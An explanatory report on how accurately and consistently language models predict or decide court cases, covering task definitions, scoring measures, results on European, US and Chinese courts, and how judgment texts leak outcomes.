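# How accurately and how consistently language models judge legal cases

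## What is a language model asked to do when it judges a case?

Large language models are computer programs that write text one word, or piece of a word, at a time, following patterns in a very large body of writing. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are among the best known. Researchers often test how well these models handle law with a task called legal judgment prediction, in which they give a model a description of a court case and ask for the court's decision. That may mean who won, whether a government violated someone's rights, which crime the defendant committed, or how long the prison term was. In this report, a model's verdict is its final answer, and the court outcome is what the real court decided. Most tests treat the court outcome as the correct answer.

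*A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traces the task to the 1950s, when researchers described US Supreme Court cases on the right to counsel by 26 factual elements, fitted a statistical formula to 14 of the cases and tested it on 14 others. Most later programs learned from many labelled cases and could answer only the question they were trained on. Anyone can now describe a dispute to a language model and ask who should win, without first training it on such cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes uses by judges, by lawyers and by members of the public, who often cannot check the answer.

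A model's verdict can therefore be wrong, or at least differ from the court's. It can also be unstable, meaning that the winner changes when someone asks again, rewords the facts, presents the other side first or objects to the answer.

### Forecasting, recovering and deciding

"Prediction" can refer to two different tasks for a model. In machine learning, it means assigning a label to an item the program has not seen, even if the item is a case that ended ten years ago. Lawyers use the word for decisions that have not yet been made. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) point out in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that a lawyer who wants the outcome of a decided case can read it. They reviewed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 and found only 12 whose data was suitable for predicting future decisions.

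Forecasting a decision means predicting it from information that existed before the court ruled. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, using 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states. At each new filing, they estimated the chances of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement. They excluded the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date, compared each case only with cases that had closed before it began, and tested on the most recent fifth of the cases. A language model extracted information from the filings and summarised them, but a statistical model with 98 features per document produced the probabilities. The study is therefore a good example of forecasting, but it only indirectly tests a language model's own verdict.

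The European Court of Human Rights publishes summaries of some pending applications, often years before it rules on them. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) built a data set from these summaries in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*. The summaries give the events as the applicant described them, since the government has yet to reply. This makes them an awkward input, but a real forecaster would have the same information.

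Recovering a past decision is a different task because the text was written after the ruling. In the simplest version, the model gets the whole judgment and has to find the result in it, which is a reading exercise, though not always an easy one. The labelling instructions in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), on the UK Employment Tribunal, require a separate result for each claim, stated from the claimant's side. A claim that fails after a full hearing is labelled as having failed on its merits, even if the judgment says it was "dismissed", while a claim lost on procedure gets a different label.

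More often, researchers remove the ruling and give the model only the section of the judgment that sets out the facts. The judge who wrote that section already knew the result and may have left clues to it in the text (outcome leakage), so this task is not forecasting. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023) distinguishes between outcome identification, outcome-based judgement categorisation and outcome forecasting. The first two recover a decision that already exists.

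The third job is to decide a case on its merits, which means applying the law to the facts and stating who ought to win. The case can be one that no court has heard. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) invented a Czech divorce and asked GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 to apply Czech law and propose how the parents should divide the care of their children. One version named the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them "Parent1" and "Parent2". The researchers added one of nine troubling facts, such as heavy drinking or hidden debt, about one parent or the other, and ran every combination 20 times. Because there is no court outcome to compare the answers with, this test can show whether a mother and a father with the same failing are treated differently, but not what share of the answers are correct.

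Forecasting how a court will rule and deciding how it should rule can call for opposite answers. A forecaster wants to know which judge has the case. *The Judge Variable* (2025) tests whether individual judges' past rulings improve predictions, and *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gives the model a profile of one judge's legal outlook, drawn from that judge's earlier opinions, and asks how that judge would answer the key legal question. But the judge's identity is no reason for either side to win on the merits. The court may also have been wrong. *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find errors in a court's judgment, rather than using the judgment as the answer key. It gives them finished Chinese criminal judgments, some with an error that the researchers planted.

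Many tests mix these tasks. Researchers instruct the model to decide a case, give it facts from a finished judgment, and score it by how often it matches the court. A high score is evidence that the model agrees with courts. Whether it is also evidence of good legal judgment depends on how far one trusts the courts and how much the text revealed about the outcome.

### What goes in and what comes out

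In a lawsuit, the plaintiff files claims, the parties argue over what happened, the court settles the facts, and the judge rules. A test-maker has to decide how much of the written record to give the model, and most often ends it after the court has settled the facts. Cui and colleagues define the "facts" in these data sets as the admissible facts that the judge summarised from the evidence. A model given this input doesn't have to decide which witness to believe, because the judge has already done so.

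Some data sets include material from earlier in a case. *JurisCTC* (2025) uses Chinese civil cases with the plaintiff's claims and a record of the debate in court, and criminal cases with a description of the facts, the articles of law, the charges and the penalties. Tests also differ in how the model gets the law. Some include the relevant statute in the question, others rely on what the model learned in training, and *LegalEvolver* (2026) gives the model tools to search 491 articles of criminal law, earlier cases, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines.

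The simplest task is to choose between two outcomes, such as a win for the plaintiff or for the defendant. For cases at the European Court of Human Rights, the model chooses between violation and no violation, and in a harder version it does so for each article of the Convention. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) notes that the court rules only on the articles that the applicant's lawyer has raised. In the usual coding, a zero for an article, meaning no violation was found, can therefore mean either that the court rejected the claim or that nobody made it.

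In criminal tests, the model usually has to give the statutory article, the charge and the prison term. Judges have the most freedom over the prison term. *Agents on the Bench* (2024) notes that the article and charge follow largely from legal knowledge, but the statute normally gives a range for the sentence, such as three to ten years for the less severe form of intentional homicide in China. If a court imposed five years and a model proposed six, the model has not clearly made a legal mistake. Test-makers therefore tend to score prison terms by how close they are to the court's. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), a test on Taiwanese law, measures the gap on a logarithmic scale, so six months too many counts for more on a short sentence than on a long one. It counts a probation period as correct if it is within a year of the court's.

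An output of this kind doesn't show why the model chose it. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) gives the example of a beneficiary who sues an insurer and loses. Two models may both answer that the court dismissed the claim and be rated equally on their verdicts, even though only one checked whether the accident met the conditions of the policy.

### Why civil-law and common-law tests look different

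In civil-law countries such as France, Germany, China and Taiwan, a judge finds the governing rule in legislation and applies it to the facts. In common-law countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom and India, much more of the law comes from earlier decisions, and a judge looks for a similar past case when a statute is unclear. The survey *How Does NLP Benefit Legal System* (2020) therefore treats predicting judgments from facts and articles of law as the core task for civil law, and finding similar cases as the core task for common law. Chen and colleagues see the same split in newer tests, between comparing precedents and attending to the exact words of a statute.

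The model's task depends on the available documents at least as much as on legal doctrine. Civil-law judges must give reasons for their findings, but common-law juries need not explain their verdicts, so a jury trial may leave no written findings for researchers to use. Taiwanese criminal judgments often have separate sections for result, facts and reasoning. Chen and colleagues kept only judgments with that structure, which let them give the model the facts and withhold the rest. For US class actions, *ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) used the plaintiffs' claims, which give one side's account. Publication also affects which cases researchers use. China puts millions of judgments online, and 78 of the 171 papers that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed used Chinese cases.

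In a typical civil-law test, the model gets settled facts and must name the article of law, the charge and the sentence, while in a typical common-law test it gets a contested record or an appeal and must name the winner. The difference is one of emphasis, since common-law countries also have many statutes and some of their tests require tax calculations under them. Still, a model's score on Chinese theft cases is little guide to how well it would judge American contract disputes. Ordinary civil litigation has been covered least. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* found no earlier data set with the full range of civil and administrative cases, which make up as much as 84.1% of court cases in the United States.

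### How researchers score verdicts

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the answer key. It means little without a baseline, which is the score of a trivial method, such as always naming the most common outcome. Lera and colleagues report that 61% of their forecasts were correct. Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases in their sample, so a program that always answered "plaintiff loses" would score about 17 percentage points lower. The baseline can also follow from the design of the test. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* uses two opinions from each case, one for the court and one dissent, with opposite answers. A model that gets no profile of the judge sees the same input for both and will be right on exactly one of them, so the baseline is 50%.

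Lopsided data make accuracy flattering. Suppose that a set has 100 human-rights cases, the court found a violation in 85, and a model answers "violation" every time. Its accuracy is 85%. Macro-F1 exposes the trick by scoring each outcome separately and then averaging. The F1 score of one outcome combines precision (of the cases to which the model gave this label, the share that deserved it) and recall (of the cases that deserved it, the share to which the model gave it):

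F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "violation", the precision is 0.85 and the recall is 1, so F1 is 0.92. For "no violation", the model identifies none of the 15 cases, so F1 is 0. The average of the two, called macro-F1, is 0.46. A model that gets 68 of the 85 violations and 12 of the other 15 cases right is clearly more useful. Its accuracy is lower, at 80%, but its macro-F1 is 0.71.

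The ranking of models can depend on the measure used. When Li and colleagues asked models whether a Chinese judgment contained an error, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking had a higher accuracy than DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking (89.3% against 87.5%) but a lower macro-F1 (0.80 against 0.83).

The flip rate measures consistency separately from accuracy. It is the share of cases in which a model's verdict differs between two versions of the input. If a researcher rewords 200 cases and the verdict changes in 30, the flip rate is 15%. A flip is a fault when the change to the input is legally irrelevant, but the law may require a different verdict when the change is relevant. A model that always answers "violation" never flips, so a low flip rate does not imply accuracy.

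Two model settings also affect the verdict. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. At 0 it takes the most probable word at each step, and at higher values it picks less probable words more often, which can lower its stability, the share of repeated identical calls that return its most frequent verdict. Reasoning settings control how much intermediate working the model produces before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* lists a "minimal" level for GPT-5, which produces little or no working, and a default of "medium". Researchers cannot always use the same settings for every model. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 at temperature 1, because those models do not accept 0, and ran the others at 0.

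### The deposit dispute

The rest of this report uses one invented case as an example. The rule is that a landlord may keep the deposit if the tenant leaves without 30 days' notice, unless the flat was unfit to live in and the landlord had been told so in writing. The tenant emailed the landlord on 2 March that the heating had failed and got no reply. She gave notice by text message on 18 March and left on 20 March. The temperature in the flat was 12°C. The question is who gets the deposit.

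Clear rules settle most of this case. Two days' notice is less than thirty, so the landlord keeps the money unless the exception applies. An email counts as writing, so the landlord had been told in writing. A lawyer might argue that reporting broken heating is not the same as reporting that the flat is unfit, but we assume here that it is. The landlord's silence makes no difference under the rule, though it may create sympathy for the tenant.

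"Unfit" is less clear, because the rule sets no minimum temperature or number of days. Two careful judges could disagree about a flat at 12°C in March. The tenant gets her deposit back if the flat was unfit, and otherwise the landlord keeps it. No court has ruled on the case, so a model has to decide it on the merits.

Four changes to the dispute recur in tests of consistency:

- Rewording: the email reports that "the radiators have stopped working" instead of that the heating has failed, and the verdict should stay the same.
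- Reordering: the landlord's argument about short notice comes before the tenant's argument about the cold instead of after it, and the verdict should stay the same.
- Changing a decisive fact: the tenant telephoned on 2 March and never wrote, so the exception fails and the landlord should win.
- Pushback: after a verdict for the tenant, the user replies that the landlord is obviously right but adds no fact or rule, and the verdict should stay the same.

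The phone call is a useful test only for a model that first found for the tenant. A model that judged 12°C tolerable had already awarded the deposit to the landlord. It will do so again, this time correctly, without considering whether the complaint was in writing.

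## How often do models reach the same result as the court?

Before language models, researchers predicted court outcomes with statistical programs that learned from labelled cases. *DRAssist* (2025) describes two of them. For the European Court of Human Rights, Medvedeva and co-authors trained a program on short runs of words in the case documents, and its average accuracy was 75%. For the US Supreme Court, another program correctly predicted 83% of individual justices' votes, but its accuracy at naming the winner of a case could be different. Adam Feldman, who writes the newsletter Legalytics, points out that a program can get most of the votes right and still miss the outcome if it is wrong about the justices who tip the majority. He also reports that the justices rule for the petitioner, the party that asked them to hear the case, at least 66% of the time, so a program that always picked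 the petitioner would be right that often.

In 2018, Chinese researchers released CAIL2018, a large set of criminal cases labelled with the article of law, the charge and the prison term. Li and colleagues tested TopJudge, a program from the same year, on a smaller version of the set for AR-BENCH. It predicted the right charge in 72% of cases and the right prison term in 35%.

Early tests of language models gave modest results. Hamilton (2023), in *Blind Judgement*, trained nine models, each on the opinions of one Supreme Court justice, and had them decide 96 real cases. They did better than random guessing, a weaker baseline than always predicting a win for the petitioner. Harašta and colleagues report that GPT-3, without training on the task, beat the baseline on a Chinese criminal data set. They also report that models without such training did fairly well on human rights cases and Swiss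 Federal Supreme Court cases, but worse than programs trained on those cases. In 2023 Shui and colleagues gave GPT-4 and several other models a search system that supplied similar cases and suggested outcomes. *DRAssist* reports that this help improved the models' predictions, but that the search system alone, copying the outcomes of similar cases, sometimes did better still.

### The European Court of Human Rights

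Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested GPT-5.4 on 30 cases about Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. They used only judgments published from April 2025 onwards because their early experiments showed that models memorise cases, especially famous ones. This reduces the problem, but GPT-5.4's training data run to 31 August 2025 and could include roughly half of the judgments. An older model's training data would have been less likely to include them, but testing it would have shown less about current models.

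GPT-5.4 read the facts and the relevant national law as the Court had set them out in its judgment, about 5,000 words per case, along with a list of the precedents the Court had cited in its reasoning. It then had to write a reasoned assessment and answer whether the state had violated Article 10. This tests whether the model can recover the Court's decision from parts of the judgment. The paper calls the task forecasting, but a real forecaster would have neither the Court's account of the case nor its list of precedents.

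Raina and colleagues compared three sets of instructions. The first specified little more than the format of the answer. The second, which a legal expert wrote, laid out the four steps of the Court's own test:

1. Did the state interfere with the applicant's expression?
2. Did the interference have a basis in law?
3. Did it pursue a legitimate aim?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society?

The third supplied the Court's official guide to Article 10 and had the model work out the steps for itself before applying them.

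The published scores cover 22 of the 30 cases, the ones that human raters also assessed. The Court found a violation in 17 of these 22. GPT-5.4 matched the Court in 18 cases (82%) with the bare instructions and in 17 (77%) with each of the other two sets. Always answering "violation" would also match the Court in 17, so these scores don't show that the model did better than that simple rule. The sample is too small to rule out some skill, since 17 correct answers out of 22 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 55% to 90%. But the researchers observed a bias towards predicting a violation, which doesn't lower the score in a sample where most applicants win.

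The researchers were more interested in the model's reasoning. Three senior law students trained in the Court's case law read each assessment alongside the Court's own. They marked which of the four steps were present, rated how comprehensively the model handled each one on a scale from 1 to 5, and rated the conciseness of the whole assessment. The steps were nearly always present, even with the bare instructions (96%), so GPT-5.4 can evidently produce the steps of the test without detailed guidance. The students rated comprehensiveness at 3.95 for the bare instructions, 4.22 for the official guide and 4.45 for the expert's steps.

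Ratings of the models' reasoning were barely related to whether the verdict was correct. The expert's instructions produced the highest-rated assessments but one fewer correct verdict than the bare instructions. Across 60 rated combinations of case and instructions, the correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct verdict was 0.08. Assessments that reached the right verdict had an average rating of 4.27, compared with 4.20 for those that reached the wrong one. The students graded the same steps that the expert's instructions had spelled out, so some of the improvement in ratings was to be expected. This affects the comparison between instructions more than the finding that ratings and verdicts were barely related.

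One of the cases, Tergek v Türkiye, shows what a rating can miss. It concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. With the expert's instructions, GPT-5.4 analysed at length whether the interference was lawful, but concluded only that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that it was not. An unlawful interference would have violated Article 10 and ended the analysis, yet the model went on to the next step. It also relied on a Turkish court's ruling that the Turkish Constitutional Court had overturned. The human rights court had settled the question of lawfulness in one sentence, because the parties agreed in their submissions that the interference had a basis in law. The model never saw that fact. On the fourth step, the human rights court accepted that bundles of photocopies can hide outside messages and that prison staff cannot reasonably check them all, a practical point that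 GPT-5.4 missed.

Raina and colleagues also had three language models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, grade the same assessments. The models ranked the three sets of instructions in the same order as the students. On individual cases, though, their ratings of comprehensiveness correlated only weakly with the students' average (between 0.16 and 0.33). The models' ratings agreed with one another more than the students' ratings did. Raina and colleagues conclude that model graders are consistent but cannot replace people. That is probably right, but the correlation is weak partly because the students gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5. When ratings vary so little, small differences of taste can hide any agreement.

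### The US Supreme Court

The scores for the Supreme Court are much higher. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* tested ten models from 2026 on 110 cases, all decided by mid-2025 and all with a dissent. For each case, the models received a short summary of the facts and a yes-or-no question at the centre of the dispute, with no information about any judge. On average they gave the Court's answer in 90.9% of cases, compared with 57.3% for always choosing the more frequent answer. Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 96.7%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.2% and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 94.9%. Qwen3.7-Flash scored lowest at 76.7%.

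The paper attributes these scores mostly to recall, because the decisions were in the models' training data. This explanation is plausible, since the justices themselves disagreed about every one of these cases and the facts alone are unlikely to point so clearly to the winning side. Recall would also explain why the models, even when given the profile of a dissenting justice, gave the dissenter's answer only 41% of the time and the Court's the other 59%. But the models would do the same if they simply judged the majority's position to be more convincing, so this result doesn't prove recall. Under either explanation, the 91% score doesn't show how well these models would do on a case that the Court has yet to decide.

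Stillwell and Harrington (2026) used a better design for that question in *Predicting the Court*. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 predict the decision in every argued merits case of the term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before the term opened, so they cannot have learned its decisions in training. Stillwell and Harrington report that the models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but that conventional measures of performance overstated their success.

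### Chinese criminal cases

Recent tests on Chinese criminal law are larger, and they allow a direct comparison between general models and programs trained for the task. *LegalEvolver* uses 1,000 cases from CAIL2018, each with a single defendant, and 2,000 cases with several defendants from a set called CMDL. The input is the description of the facts. The researchers drew equally from the different charges, so rare crimes count as much as common ones and a program that always named the same charge would score close to zero. Accuracy on the CAIL2018 cases was as follows:

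| System | Article | Charge | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small language model of 2018, trained on labelled cases | 80.6% | 76.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, no training on the task | 60.9% | 56.9% | 8.7% |
| Qwen-Max, a much larger model, no training on the task | 78.8% | 76.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 62.9% | 58.2% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own successful attempts | 79.9% | 76.6% | 20.0% |
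| LegalEvolver (Qwen3-8B, trained further to search well) | 82.1% | 79.4% | 22.1% |

On charges, the large general model is only as accurate as BERT, which is years older and far smaller. Qwen3-8B is nearly 20 percentage points behind both before training but catches up afterward. On prison terms, the trained systems are right about twice as often as the untrained ones, likely because courts tend to favor certain terms within the statutory range. A program can learn those tendencies from thousands of past sentences but not from the text of the law. The pattern is similar in cases with several defendants, where Qwen-Max predicts the right charge 83.3% of the time and LegalEvolver 84.4%.

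The results are good evidence that training helps a small model. But the comparison includes none of the strongest general models of 2026, so it is weak evidence that a small trained model would beat them.

Trained programs can also be accurate overall but poor at recognising rare crimes. Li and colleagues trained LADAN, a program designed to tell similar articles of law apart, on the larger version of CAIL. It named the right charge in 96.0% of the CAIL test cases, with a macro-F1 of 0.83. On the cases in AR-BENCH, its accuracy was almost the same, at 95.7%, but its macro-F1 fell to 0.53 because it still recognised the common crimes but failed on many of the rare ones.

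Confusion between similar charges is a major source of error. *LegalEvolver* gives the example of a defendant who borrows the victim's phone and runs off with it. Descriptions of theft and fraud in such a case can be nearly identical, but the charge depends on what the victim intended when handing over the phone. It is fraud if the victim was tricked into giving the phone up, and theft if the victim only meant to lend it for a quick call.

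Models handle cases where several charges might fit badly because they settle on one charge too soon. When a model can search legal sources, its searches keep returning to the charge it has already picked, and sampling its answers more randomly hardly changes this. This helps explain why search tools alone raised Qwen3-8B's charge accuracy by little more than one percentage point. In ADAPT, a method that Deng and colleagues published in 2024, the model works through the facts and compares the charges that might fit before giving its verdict. The name stands for asking, discriminating and predicting. GLARE, a later method, widens the list of candidate charges and retrieves the reasoning from similar cases to help the model choose among them. GLARE raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on charges from 56.9% to 76.1% without any training. Accuracy on prison terms rose only from 8.7% to 10.3%, so identifying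 the right charge more often did little to help the model match the court's sentence.

### Civil cases, partial wins and other courts

Civil judgments often have several parts. Suppose the landlord in the deposit dispute also claimed the cost of a broken window, and the court ordered him to return the deposit minus that cost. A test that records only "tenant wins" would count a model's answer as correct even if the answer omitted the deduction.

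Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, had models write judgments for 100 real Chinese civil cases in two ways. The model either wrote the judgment directly from the facts or first presided over a simulated trial, in which another model played both the plaintiff and the defendant, presented evidence and argued. The language model Kimi-K2.5 then compared each judgment with the real one and gave separate ratings on five points, including the overall result, who was liable and the sums of money.

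The amounts of money received the lowest rating in every set-up, whichever model was the judge. When Kimi-K2.5 judged directly from the facts, it got 5.44 for liability and 4.45 for the amounts. The simulated trial raised the total rating from 4.68 to 5.03 for a DeepSeek model, from 4.98 to 5.31 for a GLM model, and from 5.11 to 5.19 for Kimi-K2.5, where most of the gain came from liability. Information was also lost when each stage of the trial was summarised for the judge. When a weaker model took over the summarising in a smaller test on 30 cases, the total fell from 5.47 to 5.00. The ratings are not accuracy figures and have no baseline, and Kimi-K2.5 graded its own judgments along with the others, so they are more useful for showing where the errors are than how many there are.

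*How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) makes a separate task of predicting how much the European Court of Human Rights awards for non-pecuniary damage, meaning harm such as distress that has no market price.

For India, Raina and colleagues cite a test by Juvekar and colleagues (2025) that used law exams instead of court cases. The models beat the best human candidates on multiple-choice papers but consistently failed on long written answers. Exam marks do not measure agreement with Indian courts, but the human rights study found a similar contrast, as the short answer was a poor guide to the reasoning there too.

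### Finding and correcting a court's errors

AR-BENCH instead tests whether models can review a finished judgment, as prosecutors and appeal judges do. It contains 8,700 judgments, each with one defendant. Li and colleagues planted six kinds of error in some of them: a wrong charge, a missing charge, a prison term outside the legal range, a prison term that ignores a mitigating or aggravating factor, a fixed fine outside the legal limits, and a fine outside the permitted multiple of the money involved. The model must detect whether a judgment contains an error, classify the error as one of charge, prison term or fine, and then correct it.

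They tested 14 models, most of them from 2025. The table gives the macro-F1 of eight for the first and last step.

| Model | Detecting an error | Correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B-Chat | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Farui-Plus (specialised in law) | 0.47 | 0.41 |
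| LawLLM-7B (specialised in law) | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Every general model in the table was better at detecting errors than at correcting them, and GPT-5.1 had the largest drop between the two. Adding a charge that the court had left out was much harder than replacing a wrong one, since nothing in the judgment shows that a charge is missing. The models were worst at detecting errors in fines, especially fines based on a multiple of the money involved, where the model has to establish the amount and then do the arithmetic.

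The two models specialised in law did worst. LawLLM-7B scored far below Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size. General training on legal texts therefore seems less useful than training on the exact task, which BERT and LADAN had.

Li and colleagues also varied the input to Qwen3-Max. Adding the court's correct reasoning to the facts and the altered judgment raised macro-F1 for detection from 0.87 to 0.95, as expected, since that reasoning contradicts the altered result. Adding faulty reasoning that matched the faulty result still raised the score to 0.91. When the text of the relevant articles was added to the correct reasoning, the score fell slightly, from 0.95 to 0.93. The researchers suspect that the articles, which are the longest part of the input, act as noise.

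On a sample of 150 judgments, human annotators were clearly better than Qwen3-Max at correcting errors (0.70 against 0.54). The paper states that people substantially outperform the models in general, but the scores for detecting errors (0.50 for the annotators and 0.48 for Qwen3-Max) don't support this. Macro-F1 is just under 0.5 when a sample contains only faulty judgments and the reader spots nearly all of them, because the F1 for "no error" is then zero. Most likely, the annotators and the model both spotted nearly all the faulty judgments.

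### Do reasoning settings help?

In AR-BENCH's cleanest comparison, the "thinking" version of DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about ten points higher than the chat version at both detecting and correcting errors. Qwen3-Max's thinking preview was slightly worse than the ordinary version at detection and equal at correction. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models as a group are better at correction, but that group includes GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Comparing individual pairs is therefore more reliable than comparing groups.

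In the human rights study, GPT-5.4 produced about twice as much hidden reasoning with the Court's guide as it did with only the bare instructions, but got one fewer case right. Extra reasoning may help more when there is a definite mistake to find, such as a sentence above the legal maximum, than when the verdict depends on whether a restriction was necessary in a democratic society. Two studies with different models are not enough to establish this.

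### Why no single figure exists

Some cases are much harder to predict than others. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested models on 500 appeals that had divided the judges, and found that GPT-4o agreed with the court 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%, where a coin toss would give 50%. LADAN, by contrast, reached 96% on Chinese criminal charges. Results also vary among split decisions. Models reached 91% on the Supreme Court cases, which all had dissents, but those models were newer and the outcomes were probably in their training data.

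Lera and colleagues measured how predictability varied within a large sample of American civil cases. Their statistical model was 61% accurate overall, and 95% to 97% accurate when it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%. Tort cases, such as personal injury claims, were the most predictable, while disputes over business, intellectual property and property were among the least predictable. More information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts for the predictable cases but added little for the others. Some of the uncertainty seems inherent in the cases, so a better model would not remove it.

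The score therefore depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Data sets built from judgments leave out disputes that settled, which were 34% of the cases in Lera and colleagues' sample. Tests that use top courts leave out routine litigation. Outcome leakage can also raise the score. So a higher percentage can be the weaker result. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 77% on human rights cases with either set of detailed instructions, which equals the baseline for that test, while Lera and colleagues' 61% is well above theirs.

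## Does the text of the case give the answer away?

Most data sets take their "facts" from the published judgment, which the judge wrote knowing who had won. Judges leave out facts that turned out not to matter, spend more words on those that did, and describe disputed events according to their own findings. This is not dishonest, since a judgment has to explain its result, starting with the facts. But a model that reads these facts is also reading part of the judge's conclusion.

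The deposit dispute shows how little it takes. If the court found for the tenant, its judgment might tell the facts like this:

> On 2 March the tenant emailed the landlord that the heating had failed. He did not reply. The temperature in the flat was 12°C. On 18 March she gave notice, and two days later she left.

If it found for the landlord, the same events might read:

> The tenant gave notice by text message on 18 March and moved out on 20 March. She had stayed in the flat for 18 days after sending an email about the heating. The temperature in the flat was 12°C.

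Both accounts are accurate, and neither states the result. The first opens with the broken heating and includes the landlord's silence. The second opens with the short notice, leaves out the silence, and mentions how long the tenant stayed, which makes the flat sound bearable. Someone who had never read the rule about deposits could guess the winner of each. A model could get both versions right without addressing the hard question, which is whether a flat at 12°C is unfit to live in.

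Real judgments often contain plainer clues. A sentence such as "the tenant failed to show that the flat was unfit" reports a finding, even if it appears among the facts. Researchers can search for such sentences and delete them, but it is much harder to undo the judge's choice of what to mention and what to put first.

### How much the clues are worth

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* measured how clues to the outcome affected predictions, using 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. The programs read a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, then predicted win, loss or other. The instructions for producing the summaries prohibited stating the outcome, but legal experts still found clues to it in about a quarter of the 1,128 test claims. Nearly all the trained programs scored higher on those claims than on the others.

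The researchers then examined a simple statistical program that gives a weight to each of 5,000 three-word phrases. They had the language model DeepSeek pick out the phrases that might reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to", and it chose 200. A program trained on only those 200 phrases reached a macro-F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the program with all 5,000. Employment-law specialists who read the same summaries in full scored about 0.51, lower than either program.

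Removing the phrases, however, lowered the score only slightly, from 0.623 to 0.609 when the researchers deleted them just from the test cases, and to 0.616 when they also retrained the program without them. They conclude that published judgments are still usable for this research if someone checks them for leaks first.

That may be too optimistic, because the remaining text could contain subtler versions of the same clues as well as genuine information about the merits, and the experiment can't tell these apart. For example, deleting "failed to" from the landlord's version of the deposit dispute would still leave the short notice at the top. The list of 200 phrases is also rough. A law professor who checked a sample of 30 phrases agreed with DeepSeek on only 53%. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a common claim for unpaid wages, which the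 worker would know before the hearing. Some of the 0.56 may therefore come from legitimate information about the type of claim.

The phrase experiments used a statistical program trained on thousands of tribunal cases. DeepSeek, which had no such training, scored 0.47 when it predicted the outcomes itself and 0.54 after seeing five examples. It had less opportunity to learn which phrases go with which result in this tribunal, but language models learn the meaning of phrases like "failed to establish" in their general training.

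In some benchmarks, the input contains the answer. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested nine models on decisions from court registries in five European countries, mostly asking them to identify the type of court or document. A simple keyword search correctly identified the type of 96% of Dutch documents, against a baseline of 50%. After Ovcharov masked the names of the possible answers, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 99.8% to 52.3%. The score of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, hardly changed because it could still use a clue that the masking had missed, the name of the office that issues one of the two types of document.

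Only one of Ovcharov's tasks asked for the outcome of a case, and for that task the keyword search found nothing useful. The cases were French, nearly all from the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with 44% correct against a baseline of 32%. This score is not a reliable measure of the models' skill once the leaks are gone, because the Cour de cassation reviews how lower courts applied the law, and the facts alone are a poor basis for predicting its decisions.

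### Starting from the evidence

Another approach is to give the model what the parties brought to court, before a judge decided what happened. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) introduces LFPBench, a benchmark built for this purpose from 657 Chinese civil cases. The cases cover ten kinds of dispute, including leases, inheritance and injuries. Each includes the plaintiff's claims, a list of each side's evidence, the facts the court found, and the court's decision on each claim. The model must predict whether the court fully supported, partly supported or rejected the claim.

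Liu and colleagues compared three inputs. The model received the claims with the evidence, or the claims with the court's facts, or it first had to predict the facts from the evidence and then use its own prediction, together with the evidence, to decide the claims. The general models dated from 2024, and their accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Evidence only | Facts predicted first | Court-found facts |
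|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 51.5% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.1% | 48.1% | 49.5% |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | 40.3% | 40.5% | 40.2% |
| Average | 46.7% | 48.2% | 50.5% |

The courts fully supported 38.7% of the claims, so a program that always answered "fully supported" would score close to the weakest model in the table. Two models specialised in law scored lower than this program with every input.

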